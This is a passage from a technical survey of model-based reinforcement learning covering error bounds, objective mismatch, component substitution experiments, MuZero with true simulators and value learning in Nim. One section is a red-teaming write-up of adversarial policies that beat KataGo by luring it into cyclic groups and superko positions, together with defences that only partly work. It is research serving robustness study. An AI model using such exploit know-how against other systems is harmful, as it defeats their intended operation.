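This doesn't depend on $H$ and is exactly twice what the simulation lemma allows. A longer plan contains more transition error, but the formula counts that error fewer times. The model term in Bhardwaj and colleagues' bound grows partly because their proof applies the drift of the whole path to every reward along it. The practical case for short rollouts is instead that a model's error is often small near the training data and larger at the states a long rollout reaches, whereas $e_P$ applies the worst-case error from the first step.

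Sikchi and colleagues also ran LOOP with value functions that two existing algorithms had learned from fixed datasets. Planning with a learned model raised the average score by about 16 percent over one algorithm and 29 percent over the other. This fits the idea that value errors lowered scores more than model errors did in these tests, although planning may also have compensated for weak policy networks.

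### When an error changes a decision

All these formulas describe the worst case, in which every error pushes in the most harmful direction. They become looser when the agent learns from its own estimates. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) quotes a classic bound for agents that repeatedly improve a policy using estimated values. The bound multiplies the value error by $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 19,800 for γ = 0.99. Such numbers show how an error can spread, but we can't use them to rank the parts of a particular agent.

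An error that is equal for all actions doesn't change the agent's decision. If the value estimate is 10 too high at every state, every five-step plan scores 9.5 too high after discounting, and the agent chooses the same plan. A plan that ends the episode early is an exception because its score includes no value estimate, so the agent would underrate it relative to plans that continue.

An error's effect on the agent's choice depends on its size relative to the action gap, the difference in true score between the best action and an alternative. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) uses the fact that an error of a given size can change the choice only where the gap is at most twice as large. For example, an error of up to 9.5 in either direction can change a decision only if the gap is 19 or less. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) adds that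 confusing two actions with a tiny gap does little harm, so the damage is greatest when the gap is about as large as the error. But errors can also spread between states during learning, and even a clearly inferior action may then look best because it leads to a region of overrated states.

### Accurate models and poor decisions

These limits help explain what researchers call objective mismatch. Designers train a transition model to predict well and then use it to earn reward, but better predictions don't guarantee more reward. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) tested this by training 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a running robot. It compared each model's likelihood, a measure of how well the model predicted the next state, with the reward a planner earned using it. On data from expert runs, better predictions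 tended to go with higher reward. The link disappeared on data that covered the whole range of states.

Lambert and colleagues then changed only the last layer of one cart-pole model, about 1 percent of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98 while the likelihood improved slightly, so checking the likelihood alone would not have revealed the drop in reward. They searched for such a model deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, note that a policy can lead the agent to the few states where an accurate model is wrong, or away from the many where a poor model is wrong. They propose training the model and the policy on one shared objective. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) survey this and other solutions in *A Unified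 View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) later tested which model errors matter in *Not All Errors Matter*, using a grid world where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the twelve numbers in the state affect the task, and the others describe distractions, such as a colour and wandering objects. The planner used true rewards and exact values, so only the transition model could be wrong. Two models had total errors that differed by 1 percent, but the agent succeeded 97 percent of the time with one and 37 percent with the other, because the first was wrong about distractions and the second about the agent, key and door. Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error in the six relevant numbers.

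The task determines which numbers are relevant. When Wang and colleagues let the colour decide which of two goals was safe, the ranking of the models reversed, though their total error didn't change. The measure they use also requires knowing which numbers are relevant, and when they tried to estimate this from a learned model, the results were poor.

Cheung and He looked for the same mismatch in LeWorldModel, which predicts hidden states learned from images. They continued its training on PushT, where the task is to push a block into place, and tested planning after each pass through the data. The first pass reduced the prediction error by 32 percent and raised planning success from 90 to 94.4 percent. After that, the error kept falling, but its correlation with success was −0.01. On TwoRoom, where the task is to move through a doorway, reducing the error by 93 percent brought no detectable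 gain in success. Their test can't detect differences smaller than about 4 to 7 percentage points, so it may have missed small gains.

In PushT, the original model predicted less accurately where the training data were sparse, and planning succeeded 80 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent where the data were dense. Success also stopped rising after the first pass where the data were sparse, so a ceiling on success doesn't explain the result.

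*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports a starker case from TwoRoom. Of three saved versions of LeWorldModel, the one with the lowest one-step error was the worst at reaching distant goals. The versions also differed in how many past observations they used, so accuracy may not be the reason. Planning reached 94 percent of goals 25 steps away but only 26 percent of those 100 steps away. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) traced this decline to the planner's objective, the rule it used to score the predicted states, and concluded that the model needed no improvement. Compounding transition error can produce a similar decline.

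## Finding the faulty part by replacing it with the true one

To find out whether the objective or the transition model is at fault in TwoRoom, one can let the planner use the real environment instead of its learned model and see whether it still fails. This is an oracle substitution, which replaces one learned component with the true one and measures the change in performance. The true component can be a simulator for the dynamics, the designers' own function for the reward, or returns measured over many runs for the value. A component swap instead uses a replacement from another agent, training stage or method, which may have its own errors.

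*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on LeWorldModel. The planner normally scores a plan by the straight-line distance between the predicted final hidden state and the goal's hidden state, which serves as its value estimate. In TwoRoom, this distance is reliable only near the goal. Some faraway places also get good scores, and the agent gets stuck there. The paper replaces this distance with the length of the shortest path through a network of neighbouring hidden states from the training data. For goals 75 steps away, this raised success from 27 to about 95 percent. The new score also did better than the old one when a simulator carried out every candidate plan, so exact dynamics don't make up for a bad score. With the new score, the remaining failures at the most distant goals came from errors in the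 dynamics model.

Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, made the same substitution but kept the straight-line score. Exact dynamics raised success from 66.2 to 76.8 percent on Cube, a simulated block task. In TwoRoom, success went from 87.7 to 85.5 percent, a drop that could be chance with 600 episodes. In 86 of the 87 failed TwoRoom episodes, the search had no plan that reached the goal at either of the two points checked. Gao and colleagues conclude that the search is the bottleneck. But this kind of search concentrates on the best-scoring plans, so a misleading score could also leave it with no good ones. In tests by You and colleagues, the straight-line score didn't match their own score even with four times as many candidate plans. So the score seems to be the main problem in TwoRoom.

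### Replacing a part at test time or retraining

The simplest design is to train the agent as usual, freeze it and replace a part only while the agent acts, as researchers have done by giving MuZero a true simulator. Any change in return then comes from the part's role in decisions. This design can't reveal harm done during training. MBPO, for example, acts from a trained policy without using its transition model, so replacing the model at test time wouldn't change the agent's actions, even if the model's errors had damaged the policy during training.

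The alternative is to train a new agent with the exact part in place from the start, so that the result includes the part's influence on everything else the agent learns. For the delivery robot on the wet floor, exact values at test time would prevent the fall, which identifies the value estimate as the immediate cause. Retraining the robot with exact dynamics would also prevent the fall, because the robot would learn correct values from simulated skids, which identifies the transition model as the source of the value error.

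Retraining makes distribution shift harder to study. A robot retrained with the exact dynamics of wet floors has practised on them, so it no longer faces a shift. Retraining it with the exact dynamics of dry floors preserves the shift, but only shows whether errors in its model of dry floors caused its later failure on wet ones.

### Choosing the states and the planner

Replacing a part only at certain states can show where its errors matter. If correcting the transition model at unfamiliar states helps nearly as much as correcting it everywhere, extrapolation is probably causing the failure. In the maze with the locked door, correcting the transition model at the door alone repairs it, but the value estimate at the start remains too high. Because a planner selects plans with high predicted returns, partial replacement may also shift it to plans that pass through the states where errors remain.

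Replacing a part while keeping the planner the same shows how much that part's errors hurt the performance of the agent as built. An exact transition model might improve performance more with a planner that looks further ahead, since model error is a common reason for keeping plans short. But if researchers lengthen the plans only for the exact model, they can't separate the effect of the model from that of the longer plans.

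Researchers can also take the search out of the comparison. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, scored the same 300 candidate plans with different substitutions. They reset the simulator to the same physical state for every plan, ran the plan and compared the true outcome with the predicted one. They then split the prediction error into an offset common to all plans and an error in the differences between plans. For $K$ plans with predicted hidden states $p_j$, true hidden states $z_j$ and averages $\bar p$ and $\bar z$,

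$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_j \lVert p_j-z_j\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar p-\bar z\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \lVert (p_j-\bar p)-(z_j-\bar z)\rVert^2$$

The common offset was the larger error in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting the differences improved the ranking and selection of plans more than correcting the offset did, even though it left more error. No combination clearly showed the opposite. But when Min and colleagues carried out the selected actions in a separate test with LeWorldModel, correcting the offset worked better on two tasks. Niu and colleagues had also achieved most of their planning gain under shift by correcting a common offset. The most useful correction therefore depends on the setting and can't be identified from the size of the error.

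Min and colleagues also replaced LeWorldModel's predicted outcomes entirely with the true ones. On Reacher, a simulated arm, this raised the rank correlation between the plans' scores and their physical results from 0.46 to 0.98. On Cube, the correlation stayed near zero, although Gao and colleagues found that exact dynamics improved success there by almost 11 percentage points. The findings may differ because Min and colleagues took their candidate plans from a search that had used the learned model. Their test couldn't show whether exact dynamics would have led the search to different plans.

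### An invented example with eight agents

Suppose an agent in a shifted environment earns a return of 20 when its dynamics, reward and value functions are all learned, and 100 when all three are exact. Researchers test every combination of learned and exact functions, using the same planner each time.

| Exact parts | Return |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Dynamics | 30 |
| Reward | 22 |
| Value | 45 |
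| Dynamics and reward | 35 |
| Dynamics and value | 90 |
| Reward and value | 50 |
| All three | 100 |

Fixing the dynamics gains 10 if done first and 50 if done last. With only the dynamics exact, the planner correctly predicts which state each plan leads to but misestimates that state's value. With only the values exact, it mispredicts which states it will reach, even though it evaluates states correctly. Fixing both gains 70, twice the sum of the gains from fixing only the dynamics (10) and only the values (25).

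No single substitution therefore gives "the" share of a part. The gains from fixing one part of the fully learned agent are 10, 2 and 25, which add up to only 37 of the 80 missing points. If researchers start from the fully exact agent and put back one learned part at a time, the losses are 50, 10 and 65, which add up to 125. Fixing the parts one after another does account for all 80 points, but the credit depends on the order:

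| Order of repair | Dynamics | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics, reward, value | 10 | 5 | 65 |
| Dynamics, value, reward | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Reward, dynamics, value | 13 | 2 | 65 |
| Reward, value, dynamics | 50 | 2 | 28 |
| Value, dynamics, reward | 45 | 10 | 25 |
| Value, reward, dynamics | 50 | 5 | 25 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 29.7 | 5.7 | 44.7 |

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games. For $n$ parts, the credit of part $i$ is

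$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \left[\,v(B\cup\{i\}) - v(B)\,\right]$$

where $B$ is the set of parts that come before $i$ in an order and $v$ is the return with a given set of exact parts. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) uses it to divide the blame for a change in data among the possible causes. It is the only rule under which the credits add up to the total, parts with equal contributions get equal credit, a part that never contributes gets none, and the credits for a sum of two quantities are the sums of their separate credits. The number of agents to test doubles with every part, from 8 for three parts to 16 if the policy prior is included.

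The Shapley value is only a convention for dividing credit. An engineer who can repair only one part needs the single gains of 10, 2 and 25. The losses of 50, 10 and 65 show which part would do the most harm if it alone remained faulty. None of these numbers measures the damage done by the shift, because the parts may already have had errors. If exact values had already added 20 points before the shift, it would account for only 5 of the 25 points they add now.

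Published studies often replace the parts in only one order. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) describes a robot system that handles moving objects. Replacing its estimate of an object's velocity with the true velocity raised success from 83.3 to 92.3 percent. Also replacing its synthesized images with true ones raised success to 94 percent. True images added only 1.7 points in this order, but without a test of true images alone, we can't tell how much they would have added if replaced first.

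### Exact dynamics in value expansion

Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2024), in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods*, retrained agents with exact dynamics to test whether model error limits how efficiently they learn. Value expansion methods use a model during training to estimate an action's value, with the same kind of sum that a planner uses to score a plan. Critic expansion uses this sum in the target for the value estimate, and actor expansion uses it to improve the policy. A more accurate model should allow longer rollouts, which should speed up learning.

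Palenicek and colleagues added both methods to soft actor-critic and trained it on five simulated control tasks, from balancing a pendulum to running. The model was either the simulator itself or a group of neural networks like MBPO's. They tested horizons of 0 (no model), 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 30 steps, with nine runs of each.

Performance peaked at horizons of five steps or fewer, even with the exact model. With exact dynamics, critic expansion learned somewhat faster than soft actor-critic alone and reached a final return at most about 20 percent higher. With the learned model, it brought no considerable gain. Actor expansion didn't reach higher returns with exact dynamics, and at long horizons it often failed to learn at all. In the earlier version of the study, *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues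 saw no clear advantage of exact dynamics. The 20 percent gain appeared when they pooled the results across tasks.

Palenicek and colleagues also tested Retrace, a model-free method that builds multi-step targets from stored real experience. It learned about as well as critic expansion with the learned model and ran up to 15 times faster than critic expansion with five-step rollouts. In four small Atari-like games, critic expansion did not help at any horizon, even with exact dynamics.

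They then looked for the reason the exact model helped so little. Longer rollouts matched the true spread of returns better, but the average target was nearly the same at every horizon. The value estimate was already about right on average, which left an exact model little to correct. Longer rollouts also made the targets much noisier, but noise wasn't the cause, because the pattern remained with a deterministic policy and when they averaged each target over up to 30 samples. Changing the discount factor on the pendulum task made no difference either. In actor expansion, the gradients used to adjust the policy grew out of control on some tasks. On a running robot, this began at a horizon of 3 with the exact model and 20 with the learned one. Critic expansion didn't have this problem, so its limited gains remain partly unexplained.

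The experiment tests training efficiency, not performance in a shifted environment. The agents collected fresh data throughout, so the learned model rarely had to make predictions far from its training data. The value estimate's accuracy on familiar states is weak evidence of its accuracy after a shift. Palenicek and colleagues also left out Dyna-style methods such as MBPO, which they expect to benefit clearly from a perfect model.

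### Why an exact part can mislead

Parts that learn together can adapt to each other's errors. Suppose a transition model always predicts that a robot moves 10 centimetres too far, and the value estimate, trained on those predictions, rates each place as if it were 10 centimetres further back. The errors cancel, so correcting only one of them makes the agent worse. The performance of some agents that learn from fixed datasets collapses when they are given the true dynamics. A fall in return after a substitution therefore doesn't prove that the learned part was accurate.

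A mismatch can also come from changing a part that feeds the others. *Simulation Distillation* (2026) describes robots that learn a world model in simulation and adapt it to the real world. When the encoder, the network that turns images into hidden states, continued to learn while the reward and value networks stayed frozen, performance collapsed completely because the frozen networks received hidden states unlike any from their training. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) warns that computing Shapley values for the features of a state can mix features from different states into a state that couldn't exist. Similarly, some of the eight agents in a component table may combine parts that no training process would produce together.

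An exact simulator can add information that no learned model could have had. A single camera image doesn't show how fast an object is moving, but a copy of the simulator's full state includes the speed. If the copy includes the random number generator, it also determines future chance events. When Min and colleagues gave their models as much real history as was available, PLDM's predictions ranked plans on Reacher much better, so part of that model's apparent transition error had been due to missing information. Gao and colleagues excluded the PushT task from their substitution because of a problem with the simulator's physics.

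Before replacing an agent's value estimates with exact values, researchers have to decide which policy those values assume. If an agent always takes the long route through a maze, the exact values of its own policy only correct its estimates, whereas the optimal values also add information about a better route. An agent with exact dynamics, rewards and optimal values can act perfectly by looking one step ahead, because the values already contain the solution. If researchers use the values of the agent's own policy instead, the replacement may change how the agent acts, and they then have to measure the values again for the new policy.

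Exact values for a shifted environment depend on its dynamics and reward. After the door locks, the true values reflect the locked door, so an agent that receives them gets some of the benefit of a corrected transition model. Replacing the value estimate therefore has an advantage in any comparison of substitutions, including the invented one above.

If an agent's parts share a representation, it may be impossible to replace one part alone. A simulator can supply MuZero's true next board position but not its true next hidden state, because MuZero's training defines what the hidden states mean. Researchers have to encode the true position instead, and the result may differ from the hidden states that the value network usually receives during a search. Removing a part can also affect the others. *STORM* (2025) describes a robot's world model in which one network supports predictions of both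 the future and the reward. Training it without the reward made its predictions of the future worse. For changes in what the agent sees, *Component Transfer Learning for Deep RL Based on Abstract Representations* (2021) proposes a partial remedy, which is to freeze the transition model and retrain only the encoder. This pushes the encoder to translate new images into the old hidden states.

### Resetting and transferring parts

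When no exact part is available, researchers can reset a part or take one from another agent. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses resets to reduce primacy bias, the tendency of an agent to overfit its early data and then learn poorly from later data. The method regularly gives the agent's last few layers new random weights while keeping the agent's stored experience. This raised the average score of one model-free agent from 0.38 to 0.48.

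In *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, Qiao, Lyu and Li (2023) reset MBPO's policy and action values. This made it perform worse on Hopper, although the same reset helped a model-free agent. Training the model five or ten times as often as usual lowered returns considerably, but training the policy and values more often helped until the rate reached 80 updates per real step. Qiao and colleagues then reset the last two hidden layers of the model every 20,000 steps while training it ten times as often as usual. Returns rose on three of four tasks, and the model's predictions became more accurate. On 20 control tasks with DreamerV2, the average score rose only from 762 to 783, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

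In these experiments, the environment stayed the same while the policy kept changing. The results suggest that an overtrained model can be the first part that fails to keep up with the agent's own behaviour. They don't separate dynamics from reward, because MBPO's networks predict both. A reset also supplies no correct information. If performance improves after a reset, the discarded weights were probably doing harm, but if it drops, the part may just need time to relearn.

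Transfers between tasks give less consistent results. Sasso, Sabatelli and Wiering (2022), in *Multi-Source Transfer Learning for Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained one Dreamer agent on four tasks and copied its parts to a new agent with a new task. They copied all of the transition model except the weights connected to actions. For the last layers of the reward and value models, they added the old weights, multiplied by 0.2, to new random ones. Average returns improved on five of six tasks. With full copies of the reward and value models, agents on HalfCheetah, a running robot, didn't seem to learn at all.

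This could mean that dynamics transfer better than reward and value, but Sasso and colleagues didn't test partial copies of the transition model. They blame the copied transition model for the one task that got worse, Ant, a four-legged robot with very different dynamics. In another test, they transferred only reward models. All the agents used the same frozen encoder, so hidden states meant the same thing in each, and the new reward model received the predictions of four old ones as extra inputs. The average return on HalfCheetah rose from 1,199 to 1,882, while Ant's stayed the same. *Transfer RL across Observation Feature Spaces via Model-Based Regularization* (2022) reports that transferring either the transition model or the reward model alone sped up learning, and that transferring both worked best.

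Transferring the model without the value estimate can cause a separate problem. The thesis *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) points out that a new, random value network predicts similar values everywhere. Its training targets contain those same predictions, so its error looks small even though it has learned nothing. An accurate transition model doesn't prevent this.

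In *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (2023), Walker, Vértes and colleagues transferred parts of a MuZero-type agent. The agent first explored the survival game Crafter for 150 million steps, rewarded only for finding unfamiliar observations. It then trained on the game's real tasks for a million steps, with some parts kept and others reset. The researchers included this further training because they expected that resetting parts without it would hurt performance too much for the results to be informative. Resetting the dynamics lowered performance, and resetting the policy prior as well lowered it further. Resetting the reward and value outputs made no visible difference, but those outputs had learned to predict rewards for novelty, so they were of little use once the reward changed.

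Walker and colleagues also tested a real change in the environment, using Meta-World, where a simulated robot arm had to handle objects absent from its earlier training. The agent that kept all its parts had only a small advantage over one trained from scratch, and the advantage disappeared after about 20 million of 85 million frames. The researchers suspect that knowing how the arm moves wasn't enough when the objects were new. They didn't reset individual parts in this environment, so the result doesn't show which part failed to transfer.

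## Value estimates that fail although the simulator is exact

In the Meta-World test, the dynamics, the rewards and the values could all have been at fault. When a program plays a board game with known rules, the dynamics and rewards are exact, because the rules determine which position follows each move and who has won at the end. A bad move must therefore come from the value estimate, the policy prior or too little search. The formula for the error in a planner's score then contains only the terminal value error.

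Board games usually have no discounting, so a deeper search doesn't by itself shrink the value network's error. It helps only if the network judges later positions better, or if the search reaches the end of the game.

Giving MuZero a true simulator at test time creates the same situation.

### MuZero with a true simulator

Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero on eight tasks: three physical control tasks, the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a small Pac-Man game called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Go on a nine-by-nine board. They froze the trained agents and, on every task except Go, varied the number of simulations per move. The search used either MuZero's learned model or the environment's simulator, which supplied the true next states and rewards. In both cases, it used the value estimate and policy prior that MuZero had learned.

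With the learned model, the usual amount of search (10 to 50 simulations, depending on the task) scored 7.4 percentage points higher than no search. At 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points below the usual level, possibly because the model's errors compounded. The simulator's exact dynamics and rewards kept long searches from lowering scores on most tasks, but searches of 25, 125 and 625 simulations beat the usual agent by a median of only about 2 points.

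Ms. Pacman was an exception, since the score more than doubled when MuZero planned with the simulator and 625 simulations. But MuZero's input is only the last four frames, which don't show when the ghosts will stop being edible. The simulator's state contains this information, so Hamrick and colleagues warn that the gain may be larger than any realistic model could achieve.

The simulator also had little room to improve scores on most tasks, because agents that searched during training but acted directly from the policy prior already reached a median of 90 percent of MuZero's full score. Search at test time was crucial only on Acrobot, a double pendulum the agent must swing upright, and in Go, which wasn't part of the simulator test. The small gain from the simulator is therefore weak evidence that the value estimate limited the agent's performance. It also doesn't show how much the learned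 model had harmed the values and the prior during training.

### Search without the policy prior

Hamrick and colleagues also tested this more directly by replacing MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Their version ignored the policy prior and chose the action with the highest estimated return. Performance collapsed with any amount of search, whether the agent used the learned model or the simulator. With the simulator, the value estimate was the only learned part still in use.

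In Sokoban, the agent has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each once. An agent that did this and picked the action with the highest value performed much worse than one that followed the prior.

Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value estimate is least accurate after actions to which the prior assigns low probability. MuZero trains only along actions it took, so it has few examples of what follows an unlikely action, and an overestimate there can persist. Normal tree search seldom reaches these states because the prior directs it towards more probable actions.

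Even occasional overestimates can ruin a search that considers every action. Suppose four of the five actions are bad, and each has a 10 percent chance of an error large enough to make it look best. The agent then picks a bad action with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. The chance of making 20 moves without such a mistake is about 0.02 percent, and in Sokoban a single wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

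The collapse may have a second cause. MuZero's usual search averages the values below each action, while the breadth-first version took the highest. If one of ten values is 0.5 too high, the average rises by 0.05, but the maximum can rise by 0.5. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the loss of the prior. Both effects depend on errors in the value estimate, since the dynamics and rewards were exact.

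### Unfamiliar mazes

In these tests, only the planner changed. Hamrick and colleagues also changed the environment by training Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and testing them on new ones. Some of the new mazes came from the same random generator, while others used a hand-made layout.

With the learned model, performance improved very slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. With the simulator, it improved more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, and began to fall only at 3,125 simulations. Errors in the learned model were therefore part of the problem.

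The remaining decline must come from the value estimate or the policy prior. Even at its best, the agent with the simulator performed far worse than agents trained directly on the test mazes. The decline was smaller than with breadth-first search, and Hamrick and colleagues attribute this difference to the prior keeping the search close to familiar behaviour.

They reach the puzzling conclusion that even a perfect model can't make up for values and a prior that don't generalize to a new setting, but that if the values and prior do generalize, the agent may not need a model there. The maze results fit the first claim, but the second is less certain because a model could still correct small errors in values that generalize fairly well. The results also concern only one small game, and a different experiment with MuZero points to the transition model as the source of failure instead.

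### An attack on KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program in the style of AlphaZero. Its value estimate is its predicted chance of winning. Go programmers measure search in visits, which correspond roughly to MuZero's simulations.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversarial program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not access its weights. The adversary also used tree search, and it predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's own policy network. It learned only from its own moves, and it faced stronger versions of KataGo and longer searches as it improved.

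One adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still affect the result, and trained a new adversary. This one lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. The cyclic adversary, named for this ring, took 14 percent as much computation to train as KataGo.

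| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | With the passing rule | 100% of 1,048 |
| 4,096 | With the passing rule | 95.7% of 1,052 |
| 4,096 | Original | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | Original | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | Original | 72% of 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it doesn't beat KataGo by playing better in general.

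Humans can repeat the attack. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in more than 90 percent of games, without help from a computer. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a very large head start. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against the Go programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. With no further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo.

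KataGo isn't the only AlphaZero-style program with such weaknesses. Wang and colleagues describe an attack by Timbers and colleagues that won 90 percent of games against a private replica of AlphaZero when the replica didn't search, and 65 percent when the replica used 800 visits.

### What the network misjudges

In games that KataGo lost to the adversary, its value network typically put its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game. The estimate often changed only one move before the capture. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo can stay confident for many moves after its loss has become irreversible. The adversary's value network gave less confident estimates in the same games, and they changed more gradually.

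David Wu, who created KataGo, explains a likely cause in the edited Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group of stones is safe if it has two eyes, which are enclosed empty points that the opponent can't fill. A common rule of thumb treats an eye as false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule works for ordinary groups but can fail for a group that loops back on itself. Such rings are very rare in self-play, so the network applies patterns from ordinary groups and misjudges the rings. Wu thinks people usually learn the exception from a few examples, while a network needs many.

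The error in the value estimate is one of extrapolation, since the attacker has only led the game into unfamiliar positions without changing the rules or the scoring. Whether such a misjudgement also means the agent has the wrong goal is a separate question.

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the error inside the network. They compared a position containing a ring with a nearly identical one in which a single stone's difference broke the ring. The network's internal activity was similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed strongly. Training on cyclic positions changed the same channels, which links them to the weakness but doesn't explain what they compute.

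### Defences and newer networks

In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include positions with a cyclic attack in progress. Only 0.08 percent of self-play games started from these positions, but by May 2023 a network using 32 visits won all 50 games against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks. With a slightly different version of the attack, it won 47 percent of games against them at 4,096 visits.

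In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced the network's convolutional layers, which combine information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how new or retrained adversaries performed against each defence.

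| Defence | Adversary | KataGo's or replacement's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic positions in training, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic positions in training, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
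| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New cyclic adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Same new cyclic adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked against attacks the network had already faced. After nine rounds, for example, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries in the series, but not the final one. Most of the new attacks that succeeded varied the size of the ring or the stones inside it. Humans find these variations about equally easy to handle, but what KataGo learned from one didn't reliably carry over to the next. The new cyclic adversary in the table needed less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

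The transformer also misjudged rings, even on boards as small as 11 by 11. It lost 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional layers aren't the cause of these errors, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. KataGo's developer had proposed that convolutional layers might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, which then fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues instead suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore positions with rings.

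The gift attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo gives away two stones and expects to capture one back, but the recapture is illegal under the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position. KataGo's search applies this rule exactly, and its network receives an input marking the forbidden moves, but the network still misjudges the position. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence experiments, KataGo's developer reports that the network's predictions for these positions stay the same when the superko rule changes. The same shape occurs in normal games, where the rule almost never matters.

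Wu says in the Go Magic interview that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong, because it was trained on more examples. But there are so many possible combinations that some will always be missing from the training, and nobody knows how to make the network reliable on all of them.

KataGo began moving to transformers in 2026. Its training site announced the first official release with transformer support in July, and self-play began switching over in August. The new networks are stronger and more efficient, but the site's ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, so they don't measure resistance to an attacker. The tests by Tseng and colleagues don't show whether the new networks resist attack either, because the newest official network they tested dates from May 2024 and their own transformer was weaker than KataGo's standard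 networks at the same amount of search.

### Mistakes without an attacker

An attacker looks for the worst case, so its 97 percent win rate against KataGo doesn't mean that KataGo's values are usually wrong. The network is accurate enough on ordinary positions for KataGo to beat human professionals. A fair comparison of dynamics, reward and value also needs to include errors that occur without an attacker searching for them.

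One example is problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyōron*, an eighteenth-century collection of Go problems. One side has a string of more than a dozen stones that the opponent could capture at once, but capturing at the wrong time loses the wider fight. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a blog post about KataGo's training, reports that all earlier bots, including KataGo's own June version, failed almost completely on the problem. The post also lists large-scale fights and certain unusual shapes as weaknesses in ordinary games. The problem's author designed it to be difficult for people, so it isn't a typical position.

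Nim shows that even the normal positions of a simple game can be hard for a value network to evaluate. Players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and in the usual version whoever takes the last object wins. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one above the other, the player to move loses against perfect play exactly when every column has an even number of ones. Heaps of 1, 2 and 3 are 01, 10 and 11, so both columns contain two ones and the player to move is losing. If the last heap had 2 objects instead of 3, the right-hand column would contain a single one and the player to move would be winning, so a difference of one object reverses the correct value.

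In *Impartial Games* (2022), Zhou and Riis implemented an AlphaZero-style algorithm for Nim and found that adjusting its training settings did little to remove its difficulties. Telling odd from even is hard for neural networks, as in the bit-string environment of Zhu and colleagues. Zhou and Riis argue that the trouble in Nim goes beyond parity because the difficulties compound. They therefore tested the limits of the network separately from those of reinforcement learning, since a network that can't learn the winning rule would fail even with perfect training targets. Whichever limit is responsible, Nim shows that exact rules don't guarantee good value estimates. It is weaker evidence about distribution shift, because the program has trouble with the same game it trains on.

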